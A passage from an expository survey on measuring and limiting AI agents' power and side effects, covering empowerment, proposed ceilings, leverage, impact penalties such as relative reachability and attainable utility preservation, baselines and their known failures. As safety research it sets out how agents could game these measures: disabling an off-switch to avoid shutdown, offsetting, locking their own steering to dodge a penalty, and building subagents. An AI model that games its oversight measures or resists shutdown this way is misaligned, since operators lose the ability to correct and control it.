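where $s$ is the current state, $A$ the agent's action or sequence of actions, and $S'$ the state that follows. The maximum covers every way the agent might choose its actions, so the measure describes what the agent could do, whatever it actually does.

If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. If an agent on a grid can stay put or move one square in any of four directions, it has five possible outcomes, or about 2.3 bits of empowerment. In a corner it has three, or about 1.6 bits.

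Researchers have mostly rewarded agents for gaining empowerment, so that they learn to keep their options open. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered penalizing empowerment to keep an agent out of positions from which it could easily do damage. For example, a cleaning robot should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there.

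"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains why penalizing an agent's empowerment fails as it stands. A button that cuts the power to a million houses gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because it can only press the button or not. An agent whose every move a bystander writes down has the maximum empowerment, even if nobody ever reads the notes. A penalty could also backfire, for instance by giving an agent a reason to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

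In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) object that empowerment depends too much on how a designer encodes the agent's actions. Suppose that at each step, one agent types one of 64 characters and another picks one of about a million whole commands. Over ten steps, the typing agent can have at most 60 bits of empowerment and the other at most 200. Both might use the same computer with the same permissions and, given time, could delete the same files. A cap of 100 bits would never restrict the typing agent but might well restrict the other.

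The definition of empowerment that Salge and colleagues use has another drawback as a safety measure, because it counts only influence that the agent can sense. A robot that floods the apartment downstairs has no empowerment over that apartment unless it has a sensor there. This restriction makes sense for an animal deciding where to go, which was the original purpose, but a safety limit should also cover effects the agent can't sense.

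Two recent papers adapt empowerment. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) counts only the sequences of actions that fit within the agent's starting budget of resources. A tighter budget can reduce the score, but the power button still counts as one bit as long as pressing it fits within the budget. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates the empowerment of a person who shares an environment with a robot. The result depends on how the robot behaves, so a designer might use it to detect a robot that leaves people with fewer options.

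Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), replaces empowerment with a measure of power based on how well an agent could pursue a range of goals. Two penalties on an agent's impact, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, similarly score how an action changes what the agent could reach or achieve.

### Proposals for ceilings

Other researchers have proposed limits on whole systems, several of them in language borrowed from physics. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, define the "decision-energy density" of a person, institution or AI system as

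$$\mathcal{E} = \lambda\,\iota\,\rho,$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of decisions, $\iota$ their average impact and $\rho$ the number of processes or targets they affect. They then multiply this by the share of decisions that take effect without anyone outside having a real chance to reverse them.

The argument for limiting the rate of decisions rests on probability. If each of $N$ independent actions has a probability $p$ of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one loss is $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in 100,000, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss, and one that takes 100,000 actions has a 63 percent chance. An error rate that looks negligible for each action can therefore be unacceptable for a fast agent.

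The product $\lambda\iota\rho$ would nevertheless make a poor cap. It gives 10,000 trivial decisions the same score as one decision with 10,000 times the impact, although only the large decision might be beyond repair. It also requires a figure for impact, which nobody knows how to measure. Shu and Wei acknowledge that decision-energy is not a conserved physical quantity and that someone still has to calibrate the model for each sector.

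The limits they propose don't depend on the product. AI systems would have no authority over decisions that are very costly to reverse and no direct control of critical resources such as weapons, computing clusters or capital accounts. Outside reviewers would have to approve any growth in an AI system's permissions and capacity beyond a small, fixed rate.

Shu and Wei present a theorem that under these boundaries the highest authority stays with a human institution. The proof compares authority only in areas where the boundaries already require human approval, so its assumptions more or less guarantee the result. Shu and Wei give no figure for how costly a decision must be to reverse before it counts as irreversible.

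Their account of how such boundaries erode is more informative. A company may first automate recommendations, then low-risk actions, then exceptions, and finally the granting of credentials, saving money at each step. An operator can widen an agent's permissions in seconds, whereas a weak motor doesn't get stronger when the factory gets busier.

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, uses actual physical quantities. The proposal includes two caps on throughput:

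$$\dot W_{\text{causal}} \le P_{\max}, \qquad \dot I_{\text{irr}} \le \dot I_{\max}.$$

The first quantity is the rate at which an agent causes physical work in the world, compared with what would have happened if it had stayed passive. The second is the rate at which it processes information irreversibly, as a computer does when it erases a bit. Fagan gives no maximum for either, and says the limits describe which systems can remain physically stable and are not meant as software controls. In Fagan's numerical tests, task scores such as memory capacity replace physical work. Joules are also a poor guide to harm outside a collision, since boiling a kettle takes far more energy than deleting the only copy of someone's photographs.

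*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes legal limits on agency itself, comparable to emission standards. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI model behind most current agents.) The paper defines agency by how rigidly a system holds to its preferences, how far it proceeds without human input, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. Boddy and Joseph would train probes, simple statistical models that estimate each property from the network's internal activity, and then raise or lower the property by adding to that activity.

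This would measure an agent's disposition, not its possible effects. A hesitant agent with the password to a payroll system can still do great harm. The adjustment would also happen inside the network that chooses the actions, whereas a robot's energy filter sits between the controller and the motors. Boddy and Joseph say the approach still needs empirical testing, and they propose no specific ceiling. They define their scale by how much the probe's readings vary on a set of test cases, so it has no built-in connection to harm.

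Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, starts from what an agent has permission and means to do. Luuk calls this set of actions control, $C$, and combines it with intelligence, $I$, and knowledge, $K$:

$$\text{competence} = IKC + KC + C.$$

Every term includes $C$, so an agent with no control has no effect however clever it is. The last term represents the harm a powerful agent can do without understanding anything. Luuk offers the formula as a schematic, with each factor scored from 0 to 1, but gives no procedure for measuring them.

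Luuk tested part of the argument in a simulation where agents searched for improvements by trying out hypotheses. A highly intelligent agent picked the best available hypothesis 90 percent of the time and guessed otherwise, while an ordinary one picked the best only 10 percent of the time. In a purely digital setting, the intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one. When ten of the 100 possible steps required slow outside authorization, it finished 2.8 times as fast.

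Requiring approval narrows the relative gap in completion time between the two agents because both have to wait, and waiting makes up more of the intelligent agent's total time. If two jobs take 10 and 86 hours, adding 32 hours of waiting to each reduces the ratio from 8.6 to 2.8. The simulated agents could not bypass authorization, so the simulation can't show whether agents could bypass real approval steps. Luuk says the simulation is not an empirical model of deployed AI systems.

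Each test took 100 times as long in the physical setting, and even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time there, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting. Luuk therefore recommends putting "physics in the loop", which means making important digital actions depend on something slow or physical, such as a hardware key, a mandatory delay or the approval of several people. Machine-speed bank transfers and changes to cloud systems are the hard cases, because an agent with the right credentials can complete them before anyone reacts.

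One objection is that every complex system has a flaw that a sufficiently intelligent agent will find. Luuk accepts that control would then be futile. But the agent would also need enough access to exploit the flaw, and enough time to do so before the defenders responded. Whether it would have both depends on the system.

### Leverage

A robot arm supplies the energy when it hits something, but a software agent usually triggers effects that other people have already set up, for example by sending a payment instruction to a bank or an order to a warehouse. The leverage of such an action, meaning the size of its consequences relative to the size of the action, has no obvious upper limit.

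Fagan's theory has a formula that makes the difference explicit:

$$W_{\text{causal}} = W_{\text{port}} - \Delta A_{\text{env}}.$$

$W_{\text{port}}$ is the energy the agent itself puts into its surroundings, and $\Delta A_{\text{env}}$ is the change it causes in the energy stored there. A burning match supplies about a thousand joules. If it sets fire to ten tonnes of hay, the stored energy falls by more than 100 billion joules, so almost all the work comes from the second term. A cap on $W_{\text{port}}$ would limit only the energy from the match. Limiting the fire as well would require knowing in advance what the surroundings contain and how they would respond.

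This problem affects most of the substitutes considered so far. A rate limit, which caps actions per unit of time, doesn't stop a single message that is harmful by itself. Limits on an agent's output length or computing time have the same gap, and empowerment assigns one bit to the button that blacks out a million homes.

Cryptography provides a real example. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had independently found flaws in cryptography the internet relies on while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer, quantum-resistant US standards are unaffected. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. Even so, a week of conflicting warnings about encryption had rattled markets, according to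 *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

An earlier pair of results shows that the form of such an output reveals little about its importance. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. The July and December findings all describe mathematical weaknesses. Such a description takes up no more storage when more systems rely on the algorithm, but it is more dangerous, and the number of systems is a fact about the world outside the model.

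An output can still do harm only if it reaches someone or something. After their discovery, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These steps limit reach and don't require measuring how important the findings are. Luuk makes the related point that a mathematical theorem gives no physical control until someone builds it into a working system.

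That gap between theorem and system is narrower in cryptography than in most fields, because an attack on a cipher is software and may need no laboratory or factory. Secrecy may not last either, since two companies found weaknesses separately and note in their statement that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research. Limiting reach is therefore likely to delay harm without determining how much is eventually possible.

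Defenders can use this time to reduce the damage an attack could do, in this case by replacing the vulnerable cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own replacement to take several more years, but now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. Everyone else who relies on the old algorithms has to make the same change, and until they do, they depend on the findings staying secret.

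## How an impact penalty scores an agent's effects

An impact penalty changes an agent's goal, whereas limits on reach, speed and resources only restrict what the agent can do to pursue it. The developer measures how much an action changes the world and subtracts that amount from the agent's reward, so an agent that maximizes its reward has a reason to avoid side effects. Researchers also call the penalty an impact regularizer.

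One advantage of an impact penalty is that nobody has to list the side effects in advance. An agent carrying a box across a room shouldn't break a vase, scratch the floor or leave the front door open, and no such list is ever complete. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes low impact as the "do nothing else" part of a task. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides an ideal reward into one part for the task and one for how the agent should treat its surroundings, whatever the task. An impact penalty is a rough substitute for the second part. It relies on people having already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so that a large accidental change is more likely to be bad than good.

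### The first proposals

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed an early impact penalty in a 2012 post, *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*. If a very capable AI is going to reshape the world, its goal is the most important fact about the future, but the goal hardly matters if the world turns out much as it would have without the AI. Armstrong suggested measuring the difference between the world with the AI and the world without it, and having the AI keep that number small while it did a limited task, such as making up to a thousand paperclips.

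Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, discussed the same idea under the name "low-impact agent". *Low impact*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives the example of an agent told to paint all cars pink. The agent should not do this with self-replicating machines that keep multiplying after the last car is painted. The page's formal version penalizes a plan in proportion to the expected distance between the plan's outcome and the outcome of doing nothing.

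Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who works on impact measures, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. The hope was that "few side effects" would be a simpler idea than "no bad side effects", because deciding which effects are bad requires knowing what people value. But in the car example, owners noticing their pink cars and machines multiplying out of control are both consequences of the paint job, and people would accept only the first.

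Amodei and colleagues brought impact penalties to a wider machine learning audience in 2016. They warned that the size of the penalty may depend heavily on how a designer describes the world. For example, a spinning fan could count as an unchanging part of the room or as one that changes all the time. They also suggested learning the penalty from many tasks instead of writing it by hand, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

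A year later, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the approach a general form:

$$U = u - \mu R .$$

Here $u$ is the score for the task, $R$ is the impact, and $\mu$ sets how heavily impact counts. $R$ measures the difference between the future in which someone switches the AI on and the future in which nobody does. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the start signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing, so that the second future is a real possibility the AI can reason about.

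No two futures match atom for atom, so they describe each one by millions or billions of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is

$$R = \max_w \bigl|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\bigr| ,$$

where $V_w$ is the list of values that the measurements take in world $w$, $X$ means that the AI is on, and $\neg X$ means that it never was. An AI that took over the world would find it hard to leave every measurement undisturbed.

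Because the formula uses probabilities estimated beforehand, it mostly excludes unpredictable, chaotic effects. Suppose the AI serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and this swings a close election. The effect is large, but the AI could not have predicted it, so $R$ hardly changes.

The penalty also discourages large changes that people want, such as deflecting an asteroid with a laser. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest splitting the job of aiming the laser between two AIs that supply one coordinate each. Each AI acts as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss and its own coordinate would make no difference. With both coordinates, the laser hits the asteroid. The arrangement fails if the AIs can observe each other.

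### Relative reachability

Nobody can compute a penalty over billions of measurements of the future. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed a penalty that researchers could calculate exactly, at least in small simulated worlds. It measures an action's impact by which states the agent can still reach afterward.

Their starting point is the reachability of one state from another:

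$$\rho(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\bigr] .$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$ under policy $\pi$, and the maximum is over policies, so reachability is calculated for the best policy for getting there. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ is at most 1. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state the agent can never reach again has a reachability of zero.

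Relative reachability is then the average loss across all states:

$$\text{RR}(x; z) = \frac1n \sum_{y} \max\bigl(0,\; \rho(z;y) - \rho(x;y)\bigr) .$$

Here $x$ is the actual state, $z$ is the baseline state against which the designer measures impact, and the sum runs over all $n$ possible states $y$. Because of the maximum with zero, only losses count.

For example, suppose a room has one vase and two places where the agent can stand. The room has four states, because the vase is either whole or broken and the agent is on either the left or the right. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the agent can reach all four states while the vase is whole but only two after breaking it. Two of the four reachabilities fall from 1 to 0, so the penalty is 0.5.

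A simpler measure checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Under that measure, breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both incur the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but less than twice as much. In a room full of vases, each breakage halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so breaking $k$ vases incurs a penalty of $1 - 1/2^k$. The first vase adds 0.5 and the second adds 0.25. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback, which would bring human values back into the measure.

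### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measured impact using goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of auxiliary goals. The agent only estimates how well it could achieve these goals and never pursues them.

The full reward is

$$r_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)} .$$

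- $r(s,a)$ is the ordinary task reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less.
- $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing.
- $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it as how far the designer thinks the task reward might be wrong.

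The denominator, called the scale, is the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. Dividing by it makes the penalty independent of the units the designer uses to score those goals. The scale has to stay above zero. Arbital warns against any penalty whose denominator can come close to zero, since the agent might then spend all its effort on avoiding tiny chances of a huge penalty.

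The auxiliary goals need not include anything the designer wants, and Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. They reason that different goals often depend on the same things. Spilling paint on a factory floor sets back every goal that requires a clean floor, and breaking equipment sets back every goal that requires using it. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals is therefore likely to preserve its ability to pursue the right one, once the designers notice their mistake and correct the reward. DeepMind's summary of this research, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, suggests that this could lead to a minimal form of value alignment, since keeping an agent able to pursue the right goal may be easier than guaranteeing that it does.

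In an invented example of the formula, an agent has to cross a room with a vase in the way, and the designer has chosen two auxiliary goals. If the agent does nothing, it could achieve 10 on the first goal and 8 on the second, which involves the vase. The scale is the sum of these values, 18. Breaking the vase leaves the values at 10 and 0 and earns a task reward of 1. Walking round the vase takes slightly longer, so it leaves the values at 9.5 and 8 and earns a reward of 0.9.

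$$\text{Break: } 1 - \lambda\,\frac{|10-10| + |0-8|}{18} = 1 - 0.444\,\lambda$$

$$\text{Walk round: } 0.9 - \lambda\,\frac{|9.5-10| + |8-8|}{18} = 0.9 - 0.028\,\lambda$$

The two scores are equal when $\lambda$ is 0.24. Between 0.24 and 32.4, the agent walks round the vase. Above 32.4, even the small penalty for walking round outweighs the reward, so the agent stays where it is.

| $\lambda$ | Break the vase | Walk round | Do nothing | Agent's choice |
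|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.956 | 0.897 | 0 | Break the vase |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.872 | 0 | Walk round |
| 40 | −16.8 | −0.21 | 0 | Do nothing |

Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. An action that raised the two auxiliary values from 10 and 8 to 14 and 12 would receive the same penalty as breaking the vase. Penalizing gains helps discourage an agent from resisting shutdown or acquiring power, even though becoming better at something harms nobody by itself. Suppose the agent predicts that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. An agent that is off can't achieve any goal, so avoiding the shutdown raises all of its auxiliary values compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't count this increase. Similarly, an agent that copied an administrator's password would become better at almost any goal on that computer system, and AUP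 would penalize that gain.

Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can hinder beneficial changes more than penalizing losses does.

AUP is essentially the same as relative reachability if the designer gives it one auxiliary goal per state, namely reaching that state, and counts only losses. In practice, they differ in the computation they require. Exact relative reachability requires a figure for every pair of states, and a system with just 20 on-off switches has about a million states and therefore about a trillion pairs. AUP requires the agent to learn one set of values per auxiliary goal, and Turner and colleagues used 30 goals by default.

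### What the agent's actions are compared with

Both measures need a baseline, and the choice of baseline determines which changes count as the agent's impact. Researchers have mainly considered three.

The starting-state baseline compares the present state of the world with its state when the agent began. The inaction baseline compares the present state with how the world would be if the agent had done nothing since then. This is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison with an AI that nobody switched on, except that people may react to the presence of an idle robot. The stepwise inaction baseline, which AUP uses, compares each action with doing nothing at that step only, and takes everything the agent did earlier as given.

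The table shows how the baselines differ for a measure that counts gains and losses alike. The first and last events are based on two of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and in the other it carries a vase toward the end, where it would fall off.

| Event | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
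| A customer eats the sushi | Counts, although the agent did nothing | Does not count | Does not count |
| The agent breaks a vase | Counts at every step from then on | Counts at every step from then on | Counts once |
| The agent saves a vase from falling | Hardly counts, because the vase is still whole | Counts at every step from then on, because the vase would have broken | Counts once |

The starting-state baseline can give an agent a reason to take the customer's sushi away (interference), and the inaction baseline can give it a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt (offsetting).

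Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The starting state is a good baseline if the world already suits people when the agent arrives. Inaction from the start is a good baseline if processes already under way will produce what people want. Stepwise inaction is a good baseline if people keep adjusting their surroundings in response to the agent.

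Comparing single steps can miss effects that take time. Suppose an agent's operators will shut it down in two steps unless it disables the off-switch, and one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so the formula's penalty for disabling it now is only 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With the value Turner and colleagues used, 0.996, the penalty would be 250.

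They address this by using a model to simulate both possibilities. In one, the agent disables the switch and then does nothing for several steps. In the other, it does nothing throughout. The penalty compares the auxiliary values at the end. Krakovna and colleagues compare the two possibilities at every future step, so that the penalty also counts effects that would appear only after those several steps.

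Doing nothing can also cause harm. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that such an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A designer could instead use a policy known to be safe as the baseline, such as following the road. But someone has to work out that policy for each kind of task, and Lindner and colleagues consider this an open problem for any task that needs continuous control.

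### A price on impact

The energy filter on a robot arm rejects any command that would take the arm over its cap, however useful the command might be. An impact penalty only lowers an action's score, so the agent will still take the action if the reward is high enough. In the vase example with $\lambda$ at 1, the agent walks around the vase. If the reward for the direct route rose from 1 to 1.32, the agent would take that route and break the vase.

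Researchers deliberately chose a penalty over a strict rule against irreversible actions. Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with an omelette. Breaking eggs is irreversible, so a strict rule would forbid making an omelette, however large the reward. A penalty can allow the agent to break eggs when a high-reward task requires it, and still deter it from breaking the vase to take a slightly faster route. An operating system cannot make this distinction from permissions alone. It can keep an agent out of a folder, but within a folder the agent may use, it cannot tell a deletion the task needs from one it does not.

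The penalty for losses also has an upper limit. If an action reduced every auxiliary value to zero, the sum in the numerator of the AUP formula would equal the scale, and the penalty would be exactly $\lambda$. The agent would therefore be penalized $\lambda$ once for losing everything the measure tracks, while the task may keep giving reward at every later step. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty similarly can't exceed $\mu$, because the version of $R$ given above is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1, although they describe $R$ as having no upper bound. They do limit the task score $u$, so that a huge gain on the task cannot outweigh the penalty for a huge impact.

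The agent's behavior then depends on the weight, $\lambda$. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had already considered this procedure and thought it unsafe, because a designer might lower the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, and the next reduction might skip the safe range and produce dangerous behavior. In the vase example the safe range is wide, from 0.24 to 32.4, but that is clear only because every number in the example is known.

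Amodei and colleagues also mention giving an agent an impact "budget", which would work more like a ceiling. Arbital suggests a more modest use, in which the agent lists a plan's effects in order of size and its operators decide which to allow. Both would still depend on measuring impact correctly.

In all of these designs, the agent measures its own impact by predicting what an action will do and how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal afterwards. Suppose the agent in the vase example wrongly believes that it could glue the vase back together, and so predicts that breaking it would lower the second value only from 8 to 7. With $\lambda$ at 1, breaking the vase then scores 0.94 and walking round it scores 0.87, so the agent breaks it. Armstrong and Levinstein raise a related worry about AI systems that can modify themselves. The penalty depends on the AI's own probability estimates,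 so a change to the part that makes those estimates might change the penalty.

The robot filter also relies on a model, and it let the arm exceed its cap when that model left out a person's push. But the filter only has to model one arm, whose inertia an engineer can measure, whereas an impact penalty requires a model of everything the agent might affect.

### Making the task unable to pay

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses attainable utility preservation (AUP) in a design for corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown. The design is intended to make the impact penalty work more like a hard limit. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five scores. In descending order of weight, they reward deferring to a human, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task.

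The impact score is a version of AUP for agents that cannot see the whole state of the world:

$$U_4 = -\frac1k \sum_{i=1}^{k} \bigl|\mathbb{E}_{b}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i]\bigr| .$$

Here $b$ represents the agent's beliefs about the state before it acts, expressed as probabilities, and $b'$ represents its beliefs afterwards. Each $u_i$ is an auxiliary measure between 0 and 1, such as whether the off-switch works. Nayebi assumes that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged, so the formula can compare the values before and after the agent acts.

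The weights do the rest. Nayebi limits the task score to between $-B$ and $B$, so the most an agent can gain on the task by changing its action is $2B$. If $\alpha_4$ is the weight on impact and $\alpha_5$ the weight on the task, the design requires

$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5 ,$$

where $c_{\min}$ is a number between −1 and 0. Any impact of size $|c_{\min}|$ or more then costs more than the task could ever pay. For example, if $B$ and $\alpha_5$ are 1 and $|c_{\min}|$ is 0.1, then $\alpha_4$ must be more than 20. An impact of 0.1 would cost more than 2, which is the largest possible gain on the task. A much smaller impact might still be worth the price.

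Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, an agent with these weights always waits for human approval, sends only true messages and keeps its impact score at zero. A further theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that agents that have learned the five scores imperfectly break one of these rules over many decisions in a row.

The conditions of that theorem are very restrictive. It requires the safety margin for impact, which is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the largest total score possible in one step. The required order and gaps of the weights make $B_{\max}$ more than 4.5 times $\alpha_4$. Therefore

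$$\alpha_4 > 9\,\alpha_4\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \gamma < 0.1 .$$

An agent with such a low $\gamma$ values a reward one step away at less than a tenth of an immediate one, so it hardly plans ahead. The guarantee does not cover an agent with a $\gamma$ near the 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used.

For language models, Nayebi proposes estimating impact from distances between the model's internal representations. According to the paper, this works for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but agents that use tools for hours will need richer training data.

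Nayebi proposes building the five scores into the agent and having any subagent inherit them. An attacker might still overwrite them, and Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible altered agent, whether it will ever break the rules. Checking an agent's behavior over a limited number of steps is feasible, however.

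## Arguments that impact penalties can fail

If an impact penalty doesn't match what people mean by leaving the world alone, an agent can lower its penalty while making things worse. Several known failures come from the baseline, because each baseline either includes changes that shouldn't count or misses some that should.

### Offsetting and interference

Under the inaction baseline, an agent that rescues the vase from the conveyor belt may offset the rescue by putting the vase back. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for lifting the vase off the belt and a penalty of 0.1 for every later step at which the vase is still whole, and 20 steps remain. Rescuing the vase and keeping it off the belt scores 1 − 2 = −1. Rescuing it and then putting it back, so that it breaks three steps later, scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent scores highest by saving the vase and then destroying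 it. Turner and colleagues point out that, by the same logic, a factory robot might build a car and immediately take it apart.

The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the rescue then counts only once.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a test for interference, such as taking a customer's sushi off a conveyor belt. The test sets the task reward to zero, leaving only the side-effect term. If any behavior then scores better than the default behavior, such as doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

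Their own method rewards an agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks. By itself it fails the test, because an agent that takes the sushi keeps every future task involving sushi possible. They therefore add an imaginary reference agent that follows the default from the start, and give credit only for tasks that both agents could complete. In a world without chance, the credit for one future task is

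$$\min\bigl(\gamma^{\,n},\ \gamma^{\,n'}\bigr),$$

where $n$ is the number of steps the real agent would need and $n'$ the number the reference agent would need. If the customer eats the sushi by default, the reference agent can never complete a sushi task and $\gamma^{\,n'}$ is zero. The real agent then gains nothing by taking the dish. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in such a world no behavior beats the default on this measure.

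Under the filter, the agent also gets no credit for preventing harm that would otherwise have happened. Krakovna accepts this in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (posted as Vika, 2020). If the agent had not been deployed and someone had died in the meantime, the death would not be part of the agent's impact.

### Delayed effects

Inaction rollouts, the simulations that Turner and colleagues added to the stepwise baseline, catch delayed harm such as a dropped vase that breaks a few steps later. They don't help when the task requires the agent to set the harm in motion. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this as soon as the agent opens the door. The agent incurs the penalty then, whether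 or not it later closes the door, so it has no reason to close it once outside.

Krakovna's post describes a deadlier version, in which a car accelerates along a straight road toward a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The agent incurs a penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. At the light, doing nothing means driving on, so driving on adds no penalty, while braking would probably add one. A baseline of inaction from the start instead compares the outcome with that of a car that never moved, which gives the agent a reason to brake.

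Braking offsets acceleration, so a baseline that removes every incentive to offset also removes the reason to brake. If the baseline keeps those incentives, the agent may put the rescued vase back where it will break. Vika's post suggests keeping inaction from the start as the baseline and changing the task reward. If the agent gets 1 for every step at which the vase is whole, it would lose more reward by breaking the vase than it would avoid in penalties at 0.1 per step.

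Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks to rewarding the finished state to prevent offsetting. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects that follow the task. Many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps collecting reward after finishing has a new reason to resist shutdown. They propose using a causal diagram of the task instead, so that the agent leaves the effects of reaching the goal in place and can undo other effects. It would then close the door but leave the vase off the belt. Someone would have to supply the diagram, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state.

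Rollouts are also flawed because they simulate the agent doing nothing after the action being tested, so a simulated jump includes no attempt to land. On a winding road, an agent driving a car can be penalized for every turn of the wheel, because each turn is compared with not turning and crashing. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

### Time inconsistency

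In the red-light example, the same collision counts as a large impact compared with a parked car and as no impact compared with a car already moving. Armstrong, commenting on Vika's post, wrote that this makes the stepwise penalty time-inconsistent, meaning an agent's preferences change as its baseline moves. An agent that foresees this change may act now to restrict what it can do later.

An agent may restrict itself under other baselines too, because AUP depends on what the agent could do next. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a robot that starts eight steps from a red button. The only auxiliary goal is to press the button, and the baseline is inaction from the start. The robot is penalized whenever it gets closer than eight steps, and the short route to its real target passes near the button.

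Suppose the short route comes within three steps of the button, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. The auxiliary goal is worth $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ from eight steps away and $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ from three, so the robot would incur a penalty for the difference. If it first disables its ability to turn while walking, it can't reach the button from the corridor. Its measured ability to reach the button then doesn't rise, and it takes the short route without penalty.

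Unlike an ordinary reward maximizer, this robot gains by giving up an option it would never use, which is pressing the button. The lock stops the robot from turning, so it can't press the button. This is harmless if the button is the real danger. But the designers chose the button as a stand-in for power in general, and the robot has given up only its ability to press it.

### The subagent argument

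A subagent lets an agent adjust its measured abilities much more finely than a steering lock does. Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020) gives the simplest example. A robot must reach a blue button at the end of a very long corridor. Alcoves along the way contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designers choose a single auxiliary goal, standing on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting.

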